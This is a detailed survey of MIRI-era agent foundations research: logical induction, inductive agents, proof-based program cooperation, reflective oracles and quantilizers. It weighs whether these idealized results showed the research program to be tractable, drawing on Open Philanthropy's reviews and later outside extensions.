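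The agent could avoid the problem by sometimes acting at random. If it took the less attractive option one time in a hundred, the pessimistic trader would regularly lose money. Once the estimates were correct, the agent would lose an average of only 5 cents per decision. Garrabrant, like Oesterheld and colleagues, nevertheless doesn't want a theory of rationality to require randomization. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can almost always randomize in practice. But they can imagine situations in which an agent cannot do so independently of its environment, and they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on such situations being rare.

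The problem attracted much discussion. LessWrong's *Logical Induction* page lists Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, other posts on decision theory, and a few introductions.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer replaced logical inductors with agents that learn only from the rewards they actually receive. They describe their theory as partly inspired by the original logical induction paper, which none of them co-wrote. Oesterheld and Conitzer worked at Carnegie Mellon University and Demski at MIRI.

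In their theory, an agent faces an endless series of decisions. For each one, it chooses one of several options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given. Hypotheses replace the traders of logical induction. In every round, each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

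An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, it must have good reason to reject a hypothesis. The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If the agent rejects a hypothesis only finitely often, there is no further requirement. If it does so infinitely often, it must also test the hypothesis infinitely often by taking the option the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total reward from these tests minus the total it promised, and this record must fall without limit at the times of rejection. For example, a hypothesis that promises 0.9 when the actual reward is 0.5 loses 0.4 per test, so its record after 100 tests is −40.

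The two conditions work together. Suppose an agent chooses in each round between a known payment and a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise. The agent can't calculate these digits or guess them better than chance.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises exactly that amount. It always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least the known payment.
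2. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than one half. It does better than it promised on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The estimate must eventually be at least about one half.
3. The agent's average reward must match its estimates, so it has to take whichever option is better in nearly every round.

If the known payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent's average reward approaches 0.55. It would get 0.45 by always accepting the payment and 0.5 by always betting.

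The theory also covers decisions whose payoffs depend on what the agent chooses. In one example, the first option pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program would contradict itself, because it would know which option it was going to take and would prefer the other. A BRIA gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, while a hypothesis that predicts 1/2 for the first is always right, so the agent learns to take the first option in nearly every round.

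Researchers who study learning from rewards usually judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more another option would have earned than the one it took. In this example the agent's regret is one half every time it takes the first option, even though no other behaviour would have earned it more.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a second example, based on Newcomb's problem, in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes the first option. The first option pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and the second pays *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that always takes the second has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimizing regret would mean earning a third as much. BRIAs learn to take the first option, as evidential decision theory recommends.

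### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that meets both conditions by holding an auction before each decision.

Every hypothesis has an account, which starts empty. It bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is lower. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. It then pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose one hypothesis has a balance of 2 and promises 0.6, and another has a balance of 0.1 and promises 0.9. They bid 0.6 and 0.1, so the first wins. If the reward is 0.5, its balance falls to 1.9.

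A hypothesis that makes exaggerated promises soon runs out of money and can no longer win. To give every hypothesis more chances, the agent also pays each one a small allowance in every round. The allowances for any one hypothesis must add up to infinity over time, and the average total paid per round must shrink to zero. For example, in round *n* the agent could pay 1/(*n* *i*²) to hypothesis number *i*.

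The agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by at most the allowances it has given out. With this formula, the allowances for all hypotheses over the first 1,000 rounds add up to about 12.3, so the agent overestimates its reward by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

The formula gives very little to hypotheses further down the list, however. If established hypotheses keep bidding 0.5, the tenth hypothesis must save more than 0.5 before it can win an auction, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. Replacing *n* with √*n* in the formula shortens the wait to about 660 rounds, but raises the limit on overestimation in the first 1,000 rounds to about 0.1 per round. Both formulas satisfy the theory, which guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, so someone building such an agent would have to choose between them on other grounds.

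The construction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, and some extra time is unavoidable. If a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it, so the agent would keep rejecting the hypothesis without ever testing it.

### Games between inductive agents

Oesterheld and colleagues proved a "folk theorem" for BRIAs that play a game against each other repeatedly. Game theorists use that name for results showing that a game has many possible long-run outcomes. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee by choosing one fixed action, some pair of BRIAs will settle arbitrarily close to that pattern. In Howard's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 point by defecting, so the theorem allows mutual cooperation at 2 points each, even though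 each BRIA tries to maximize its reward in the current round only.

The proof describes how two such agents might cooperate.

1. In most rounds both cooperate, and each estimates a reward of, say, 1.5 points. This is below what they actually get, so neither overestimates.
2. Some hypotheses recommend defecting and promise 3 points. The agents reject them, so they must also test them.
3. They run the tests only in occasional rounds when the other player defects. Defecting then earns 1 point, and the hypothesis falls 2 points short of its promise.
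4. The record of every hypothesis that promises more than 1.5 points therefore falls without limit, and the agents may go on rejecting it.

The agents cooperate because each has seen defection do badly whenever it tried it. The threat of future punishment plays no part, because neither agent cares about future rounds. Yet the rejected hypotheses are correct about the rounds in which the other player cooperates, and an agent that tested defection in one of those rounds would earn 3 points. The cooperation depends on both agents choosing the same rounds for their tests and punishments, and the proof builds this coordination into the agents.

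The theorem also allows play that is almost always mutual defection, or that favours one player. In this respect it resembles Tennenholtz's theorem about programs that read each other's code. Its advantage over theories based on regret is that it permits cooperation, whereas regret-minimizing learners necessarily end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with some randomization could be used to build BRIAs. They also ask whether a stronger version of their criterion would make an agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability, as a logical inductor's prices do in the limit.

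### Bets that no proof can settle

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) studied claims for which it is hard to decide which bets in a market have won. They call logical induction the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature" but propose an alternative to it.

Some claims, such as "Bob will die", will eventually be confirmed if they are true. For this claim, a market can sell an asset that pays $1 when Bob dies. Other claims, such as "Bob is immortal", will eventually be refuted if they are false. Here the market can sell an asset that pays $1 immediately, and the owner has to return the dollar if Bob dies.

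But many mathematical claims are of neither kind. One example is the claim that an infinite grid of black and white squares contains an entirely black column. Nobody can confirm this by looking at finitely many squares, because a white square might appear further up the column, or refute it that way, because an all-black column might lie further to the right.

Checking a larger square section of the grid each day doesn't always settle the bet, even approximately. If the square in column *x* and row *y* is black when *x* is at least *y* and white otherwise, the last column of every section is entirely black. The claim therefore looks true every day, even though every column eventually turns white. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that no program can calculate a daily value that converges to $1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and to $0 for every false one.

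They solve this by treating each bet as a game between two players. A player who holds the bet on a black column names a finite set of columns, and the opponent then names a finite set of rows. This leaves a finite question that anyone can check, and the holder wins $1 if the answer is in their favour. In the example above, the opponent wins by naming a row higher than the number of any column the holder chose. The market price is what traders will pay to play the holder's side, so it isn't exactly a probability. A trader who is certain that a black column exists but has no idea where to find it would pay less than $1.

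Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make three criticisms of logical induction. Its market rules use logical relations such as "or", but not the relation between a general statement and its instances. If someone proves "*P* or *Q*", a share in *P* and a share in *Q* are together worth at least $1, but the rules contain nothing comparable for "some number has property *P*". A logical inductor also depends on a particular formal theory, so it can't justify trusting that theory. Finally, the method doesn't extend easily to claims outside formal logic.

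These outside authors still draw heavily on logical induction, reusing part of its technique to compete with the original result. They let polynomial-time programs trade, combine the programs into one aggregate trader, and set prices at which that trader's demand balances. They cite Oesterheld's work as another example of this kind of market.

### Computable probabilities and arithmetic

Philosophers who study inductive logic have long tried to assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. Hilary Putnam wanted the language to be rich enough for science and the probabilities to be accessible to people or machines. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) proved in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that these aims conflict once the language includes arithmetic.

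They begin with a rule named after Haim Gaifman, which supplies the relation that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh found missing from logical induction. Under this rule, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that at least one of the first *n* numbers has it. The rule has drastic consequences for pure arithmetic, even though it seems natural.

PA can settle any claim that a finite calculation can check, so each of these claims must have a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. By Gaifman's rule, the same holds for claims that some number has a checkable property, and then for claims with any number of further quantifiers ("for some" and "for every"), which covers every sentence of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no program can calculate these probabilities, even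 in the limit. Therefore, no version of logical induction can fully obey Gaifman's rule.

Mercier and colleagues next tried a weaker requirement, under which the probabilities only have to respect what PA can prove. Every theorem of PA must have probability 1. If PA proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other holds must be the sum of their probabilities. Some limit-computable probabilities meet this requirement, but no computable ones do.

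1. Suppose a program could calculate such probabilities to any precision. List all the sentences of arithmetic and go through them in order, accepting either each sentence or its negation.
2. At every step, the sentences accepted so far have a positive probability of all being true. At least one of the two choices keeps it positive, and the program will eventually detect one that does.
3. The accepted sentences never contradict one another or PA, because PA would refute such a combination and its probability would be 0.
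4. The program would therefore produce a consistent extension of PA that settles every sentence. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can do this.

Logical inductors don't violate this theorem. A program can calculate their prices for any given day, but those prices don't yet respect everything PA can prove. For example, a theorem that nobody has proved yet may have a price of 0.7. The prices fully respect PA only in the limit, which no program can calculate, so logical induction achieves as much as the theorem allows.

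The theorem also implies that no logical inductor for PA has a computable rate of convergence that covers all sentences. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its final value. Running the inductor until that day would give the final price to within that margin. The final prices would then be computable, which the theorem rules out.

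Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities nearly useless. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know roughly how fast their estimates converge. With a limit-computable probability, nobody can tell at any stage whether the current value is close to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. This is a fair criticism of a logical inductor's limiting prices, but it has less force against the daily prices, because the definition of a logical inductor concerns how traders fare against those.

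Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that "learns *logically*". They suggest looking for a middle ground between knowing every theorem and ignoring logical relations altogether. Logical induction was designed to provide this, but they don't mention or cite it. They were working on almost the same problem ten years after the result was published, though a single paper can't show how widely philosophers know it.

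### Proposals from 2026

Levine suggests using logical induction in program games. FairBot needs a proof that its opponent cooperates, whereas a logical inductor could assign a probability to the sentence "my opponent cooperates" and update it while the search for a proof continues. This would help an agent that meets an unfamiliar program. Levine doesn't develop the idea into a theorem.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo mentored a project in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, that proposes two other uses for logical induction. The first is a theory of action. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements about its own beliefs, and if a machine carries out some of those beliefs, the inductor should learn that they come true because it holds them. The project defines actions as beliefs of this kind, and goals as likely statements that depend on them. The eventual aim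 is to derive the actions and payoffs in a game from the players' beliefs, whereas game theorists normally specify both at the start.

An awkward consequence of this approach is that an inductor stops making choices as its beliefs settle, if choosing means being uncertain about what one will do. Ngo has suggested starting instead from an earlier theory of probabilistic logic, in which a reasoner always keeps an infinitesimal uncertainty about its own beliefs.

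The second proposal reinterprets the agent that always takes $5 over $10. Garrabrant treated this behaviour as a failure. It depends on the order in which the algorithm lists its traders, and the project suggests that this order could represent the agent's preferences, in which case the agent prefers the $5. That would explain the behaviour, but a designer who wants the agent to take the $10 would learn only to try a different order.

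Both proposals have to deal with how much computation logical induction requires. The algorithm must eventually account for every efficient trader, because any trader it left out might exploit the prices. The project suggests protecting the prices only against traders with short descriptions, but it is not yet known which of the original guarantees would survive.

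## Do quick solutions to idealized problems show that the program was tractable?

About three and a half years separate the 2013 workshop on modal agents from *Logical Induction*, and only eleven people wrote the papers that introduced the four results. That record suggests an argument about agent foundations as a whole:

1. The problems were open, and people who knew them considered them hard.
2. A few people solved several of them within about three years.
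3. The solutions were real progress on what alignment needs.
4. The remaining problems would therefore probably yield to similar effort.

MIRI's researchers made different parts of this argument at different times. In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a version of their 2014 plan, they argued that people could already make progress on foundational research, and that the design of reliable agents offered the largest number of tractable questions. In his July 2015 fundraiser post for MIRI, Soares wrote that the approach could "scale up dramatically" because it had produced far more open problems than the institute's three researchers could study. He added that people had a good record of laying theoretical foundations decades early, as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church did for computing. In September 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) called the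 extension of probability theory to logical facts "surprisingly tractable" and listed questions that MIRI's work had answered.

### How long the problems had been open

| Problem | Earlier work | Solution | Authors of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between programs that aren't copies | Howard's MIRROR, 1988 | Modal agents, 2013; limited proof length, 2016 | Six, then one |
| A large class of strategies with a grain of truth | Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, 1993; Hutter lists the problem as open, 2009 | Reflective oracles, 2015; learning agents, 2016 | Four across two papers |
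| Probabilities for logical sentences that a program can approximate | Sawin and Demski's impossibility proof, 2013; MIRI's agenda, 2014 | Logical induction, 2016 | Five |

The grain of truth problem fits the argument best, since economists had published impossibility proofs about it and it stayed on Hutter's list for seven years. Quantilizers, which are not in the table, fit worst. The proof of Taylor's bound takes three lines, so the hard part was finding the right question.

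Logical uncertainty was also a real obstacle. Soares explains that some earlier methods treat the infinitely many induction axioms of Peano arithmetic as independent. If each axiom had a probability of 0.9, the probability that the first hundred were all true would be about 0.00003, and the probability that all of them were true would be zero. A reasoner with these probabilities can't suppose that arithmetic is true and work out what follows.

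MIRI's researchers reached logical induction through two papers posted in April 2016. One described how to respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The other described how to learn from patterns, so that a reasoner who has seen many digits of π considers a distant digit equally likely to be 3 or 5. Soares found neither paper compelling by itself. The simple methods for the two tasks didn't fit together, but attempts to combine them led to logical induction within five months.

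However, a problem's age is weak evidence of its difficulty, because a problem can stay open when few people work on it. Soares himself partly explained MIRI's success this way, writing that its most interesting findings came from "low-hanging fruit on strange branches" and that some deep problems may be ill-suited to standard methods without being especially hard. Löb's theorem and reflective oracles, for example, are unusual tools for game theory.

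This explanation makes the speed easier to believe but weakens the prediction of further progress. If the problems were solved quickly because nobody had tried the right tools before, they were easier than they looked. Their solution then gives reason to expect more easy results in neglected areas, but little reason to expect progress on problems that stay hard after people have tried those tools.

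### Definitions and usable methods

Whether the solutions were progress on alignment depends partly on what one expects from a solution. The guarantees for logical inductors hold only after enough time, and those for DupocBots only with a high enough limit on proof length. Neither theory gives a usable figure for how much is enough, so an engineer with a fixed computer and a deadline can't rely on either result.

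An anonymous reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, the April paper about logical relations, raised this objection. The paper's criterion lets a system be certain of a claim it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computation. The reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave the example of Q-learning, a common method for learning to estimate future reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate that reward, and researchers found that a corrected version, double Q-learning, improved the performance of deep learning systems.

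Soares's defence is that people need a clear definition of a problem before they can look for a good algorithm. Besides chess, he cited probability theory. For centuries, people who tried to formalize uncertainty ran into paradoxes, until Kolmogorov and others put the subject on firm foundations. Engineers don't build perfect Bayesian reasoners, but they use the theory to check, for example, whether a system gives some possibility a probability of zero and so can never learn that it is true. Soares also reported that DeepMind's founders counted Legg's thesis, which described how to solve reinforcement learning in principle, among four signs that it was time to work on general AI.

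Soares gave a similar answer to complaints about running time. Earlier theories of ideal induction were uncomputable, so he considered even a doubly exponential algorithm an advance. Another reviewer expected real systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs. Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work if the method it approximates wouldn't work.

Readers of Soares's 2015 post disputed the history. jacob_cannell argued that AI is a field of approximations, in which people judge techniques by experiment. Soares pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from hand-written rules. He said their builders could have claimed that the world is too messy for exact theory, but Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of improvised solutions. jacob_cannell answered that these models had displaced expert systems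 in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks later replaced most of the rest. If so, a good definition helped in some areas, but the most successful systems came from other work.

Yudkowsky described the path from theory to practice in an email that Soares reprinted with comments. His example was utility indifference, the attempt to build an agent that doesn't care whether people use its off switch. In his account, researchers first have to recognize that this is an open problem, then solve it for agents with unlimited computing power, and "much later" find a version that works with real machine learning.

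On this view, MIRI's results can be real progress even if nobody can run them. But then success with unlimited computing power gives little indication of how long the practical version will take. In chess, for example, the gap between the two was forty-six years. Quantilizers are the exception among the four results, because best-of-*N* sampling is a substitute that needs little computing power.

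### The problems that remained

The prediction about the remaining problems assumes that they resemble the solved ones. One reason to doubt this is that MIRI's researchers deliberately chose problems on which they could do productive mathematics immediately. Suppose a field has twenty problems, of which five need a year of work each and fifteen need a century each. A group that starts with the easier ones will solve all of its first five problems and then hardly any of the rest.

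Choosing well is still an achievement. MIRI put logical uncertainty on its agenda in December 2014, twenty-one months before *Logical Induction*, so its researchers had correctly judged in advance that they could make progress there. But that agenda had six topics, and all six reappear in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems that Demski and Garrabrant published in 2018 and 2019. The survey concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, and it names ten major open problems under four headings:

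- **Decision theory:** logical counterfactuals, environments that contain copies or predictions of the agent, and a version of updateless decision theory for agents that are uncertain about logic.
- **Embedded world-models:** logical uncertainty, models at several levels of description, and what to do when a goal refers to things that turn out not to be fundamental.
- **Robust delegation:** trusting agents smarter than oneself, learning someone else's values, and building agents that accept correction.
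- **Subsystem alignment:** preventing a search process from creating subsystems that work against it.

Logical uncertainty was still on the list two years after logical induction. The other results had also solved only parts of larger topics.

The results left the problem of logical counterfactuals open, for example. An agent that can prove it will take one action may still need to know what would happen if it took another. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a version of the choice between $5 and $10 in which the agent relies on proofs instead of market prices. The agent looks for a proof of what each choice would earn, takes the $5 if it proves that this earns more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

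1. If *P* has a proof, the agent finds a proof in favour of the $5 and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the agent's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. An agent that searches for long enough therefore takes the $5.

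The theorem that makes two FairBots cooperate leads this agent to a bad choice, and more computing time doesn't help. Soares had counted a related question as answered in 2016. The question was what simple rule earns more than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and more than evidential decision theory in a variant where a choice is only a symptom of a disease. The proposed rule uses a causal graph that includes non-causal dependencies, but someone still has to work out those dependencies, which is a large part of the problem of logical counterfactuals. The inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by learning only from rewards they actually receive.

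By the end of 2020, researchers had developed new frameworks for two of the survey's difficulties. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) presented them as MIRI's most interesting public work that year. One difficulty is how to describe agents inside other agents, which matters for subsystem alignment. The usual model starts with an agent and an environment that exchange signals through a fixed channel. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames instead derive the division between agent and environment from how someone chooses to carve up a situation, and he used them to define subagents.

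The other difficulty is that an agent smaller than the world can't include an exact description of the world among its hypotheses. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for reasoners in this position, which Kosoy's earlier work on incomplete models had also considered. MIRI thought it might also be useful in decision theory and in reasoning about logic. Both frameworks let researchers state the problems more exactly, but MIRI presented them as a starting point for further work, not as solutions.

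### Open Philanthropy's reviews

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy organized the most thorough outside assessment of this research. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous eighteen months that it considered especially noteworthy, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about themselves. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student, and four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Daniel Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, also spent about a hundred hours studying the agenda, and the staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

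Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, tentatively, that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors' discussion suggested that the reviewed output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date.

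The review is a poor test of the four best-known results, because logical induction was the only one of them in the sample. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid older papers that Christiano might have co-written. MIRI hadn't written up logical induction and wanted to keep it confidential, so it had no external reviewer, and Dewey and Christiano assessed it from a presentation. The sample also left out the solution to the grain of truth problem, which Soares thought more likely to impress outsiders than any of the four written papers. He put the chance of a good external review at 40 percent or more.

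Soares had made such forecasts for the other papers before the reviews came in. For *Inductive Coherence* he gave a 60 percent chance of an indifferent external review, and 20 percent each for a good and a bad one. One reviewer was "not extremely impressed", and Soares agreed. His forecasts were less accurate elsewhere. He gave a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about a theorem prover that reasons about itself, only a 10 percent chance of a good external review, but its reviewer was the most impressed. He also expected no serious technical flaws, but a reviewer found gaps in the main proof of the April paper about patterns, and Taylor had to post clarifications.

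MIRI had warned that busy reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the reviewers' verdict is only weak evidence against the program, but outsiders also had no quick way to confirm the progress that the tractability argument assumes.

One outsider was much more enthusiastic the following year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), dated 16 October, announced a new grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look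 like a special endorsement.

The new grant was $1.25 million a year, close to the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. Open Philanthropy's staff remained sceptical on balance, but thought there was now a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. That is a reason to fund unusual research, but it is a much weaker claim than that the remaining problems would probably be solved.

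### Dewey's doubts and the replies

Dewey objected to more than the pace of research. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), he considered the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete, principled account of reasoning and decisions. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, count this among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Dewey estimated that the research, once highly mature, would have about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10 percent chance if they did a reasonable amount.

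Both estimates are conditional on the research succeeding. Someone could accept that MIRI would solve every problem on its list and still share Dewey's doubts, so he was disputing the relevance of the solutions rather than the tractability of the problems.

He gave three main reasons. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system, although two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the approach. He also thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, because this fits existing machine learning and doesn't require researchers to find and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance.

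Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalties for complexity and tree search. He thought the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes was a better comparison, and that the usefulness of Bayesian ideas in machine learning showed that basic theory can help AI research. Another commenter compared the research to temporal logic, which programmers use to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". Temporal logic doesn't describe a whole program, but it helps people avoid errors when several processes use the same data. A theory of reasoning could be useful in the same limited way, even if it isn't the complete description that Dewey thought unlikely to apply.

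Some commenters also questioned Dewey's preferred alternative, which Christiano had done most to develop. One suggested that it looked more promising only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano, who co-authored two of the four results, answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticize and that MIRI would face many of the same difficulties. In particular, he thought logical inductors had reliability problems similar to those of machine learning.

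Dewey said the evidence most likely to change his mind would be a successful attempt to apply such theories to existing systems. AlphaGo, for example, can't complete a search through possible games, so it has to estimate the result. This is a form of logical uncertainty, so a theory of logical uncertainty might help explain how AlphaGo could fail. Carey's 2019 experiments with quantilizers came closest to such a test for any of the four results, and their findings were mixed.

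### Progress after 2016

Soares had expected MIRI's choice of problems to become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving them or failing to. But MIRI soon moved its main effort elsewhere. It says that from 2017 to 2020 it focused mostly on new research directions that involved more engineering, including an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that didn't depend on current machine learning.

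MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported "less concrete progress than we expected" on these directions. In MIRI's longer update that month, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

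This project's failure shows that the same leaders could be too optimistic about how fast they would make progress on foundational work. It doesn't show that the older problems were intractable, because agent foundations was a separate project, which MIRI had continued on a smaller scale. The leaders were also unsure whether the failure came from the subject or from their own execution, so outsiders should be equally careful about attributing the earlier successes to the subject.

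At the end of June 2024 the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time. The original argument for tractability includes no estimate of how much work remains, so we can't tell from it whether the problem would take ten years to solve or fifty. AI has also advanced mainly through deep learning since 2016, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisors expected the research to help least.

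Other observations favour the argument. Two groups filled the gap in Self-AIXI in 2025, two years after Catt and colleagues described it. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues settled several problems about bounded programs that Critch, Dennis and Russell posed in 2022. Most of these researchers had never worked at MIRI, so the early successes can't have depended only on a few unusually talented people at MIRI. The later results suggest that well-posed questions within these theories can often be solved within a few years.

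But the newly solved problems were again ones that people could state exactly and attack with existing techniques. Even so, work on some of them ran into older obstacles. For example, nobody knows whether two bounded PrudentBots cooperate. Solving logical counterfactuals would be much stronger evidence of tractability, because researchers still lack an agreed definition of what they are looking for. AI tools may not provide one soon, since even Duclaux and colleagues wrote their definitions themselves.

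## Why outsiders extended some of the results more than others

Most of the researchers who settled the newer problems had never worked at MIRI, but they worked mostly on two of the four results. The table lists the first and latest known extensions by teams with at least one outside author, meaning someone who neither worked for MIRI nor helped write the original paper.

| Result | First published | First outside extension | Latest outside extension | What later authors reused | Ties to the original community |
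|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based cooperation | Preprint and workshop paper, 2014 | Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022 | Duclaux and colleagues, 2026 | The technique, though some authors took up only the problem | Critch had worked at MIRI |
| Reflective oracles | LORI, 2015 | Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016 | Kusum, 2026 | The technique | Original authors co-wrote later papers, and Wyeth mentored Kusum |
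| Quantilizers | AAAI workshop, 2016 | Everitt and colleagues, 2017 | Turner and Tadepalli, 2022 | Separate parts, such as the random choice or the definition | Taylor commented on the 2017 paper |
| Logical induction | Preprint, 2016; TARK, 2017 | Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023 | Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024 | The market argument, in altered form | Demski, a co-author in 2023, worked at MIRI |

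The table omits Oesterheld's 2019 simulating program because it solves the same problem as FairBot with a different technique. It also omits the 2026 proposals for logical induction because nobody has turned them into theorems yet.

Citation counts are a poor guide to these differences. Lin and colleagues derive FairBot's cooperation with itself in an appendix, but their own method relies on language models that read and rewrite strategies. Their citation carries the same weight as one from Duclaux and colleagues, who rebuilt the whole theory. Papers with several versions also collect extra citations. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026), for example, cites both the preprint and the workshop paper on proof-based cooperation. Counts can be too low as well, because a developer who uses best-of-*N* sampling has no reason to cite Taylor.

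### Fields that already had the problem

A result has a ready audience if it answers a question people in some field are already asking. Reflective oracles fit this explanation best. Hutter had listed the grain of truth problem as open six years before the oracles appeared, and AIXI researchers already worked with mixtures over programs. When Catt and colleagues left a similar gap in Self-AIXI, two groups saw that the oracles could fill it.

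Proof-based cooperation also had an audience among people who study program equilibrium. *Parametric Open Source Games* thanks Davide Grossi of the University of Groningen in its acknowledgements for introducing its authors to computational game theory, which suggests that they reached the subject at least partly through an established academic field.

Logical induction is the worst fit for the idea that outsiders extend results that address problems they already have. Philosophers already had the problem, yet Mercier and colleagues did not mention logical induction when they asked for something close to it. People in a field also have to recognize a result as an answer to their question. Philosophers in Putnam's tradition look for a single probability function, whereas a logical inductor is a series of changing prices.

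Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein made their work easier for game theorists to recognize by including a small dictionary in their 2016 paper. It translates "agent" as "player", "stochastic policy" as "mixed strategy" and "reward" as "payoff". Wyeth and colleagues reprint the dictionary.

### Small, stated puzzles

Proof-based cooperation has the best supply of small puzzles. Critch, Dennis and Russell numbered their open problems, and the third was just to determine how DupocBot and CupodBot play against each other. A newcomer can understand that problem in a few minutes and knows the answer is one of four pairs of actions.

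But this list appeared eight years after the original paper, whose own open problems were much vaguer, and the people who wrote it were already extending the theory. The puzzles can therefore help explain why work continued after 2022, but not why it started.

Levine's survey shows that some results come with more open problems for outsiders than others. Its section on cooperation explains both FairBot and logical induction to mathematicians with no experience of AI safety, but ends with an open problem about the length of proofs, which relates to FairBot and not to logical induction.

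Researchers on reflective oracles also have precise questions to work on. Machines with access to any reflective oracle can sample from every computable probability distribution. Each oracle also lets them sample from some noncomputable distributions, which vary from oracle to oracle. Wyeth and colleagues ask whether any noncomputable distribution can be sampled with every reflective oracle.

This explanation works worst for quantilizers, which also had exact questions. Everitt and colleagues asked when an agent could adjust its own reward threshold as it explores, so the designer doesn't have to set it. They also asked whether a stronger guarantee is possible if the agent can learn about a state's reward from a different state. Neither question seems to have led to further work.

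### The cost of learning the method

Logical induction is the best example of how people can stay away from a result that takes a lot of work to learn. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain why its market needs to be so complicated. The simplest market would pay $1 for a share in a sentence once someone proves it. If nobody can prove or refute the sentence, shares in it and in its negation would both be worthless, although exactly one of the two is true.

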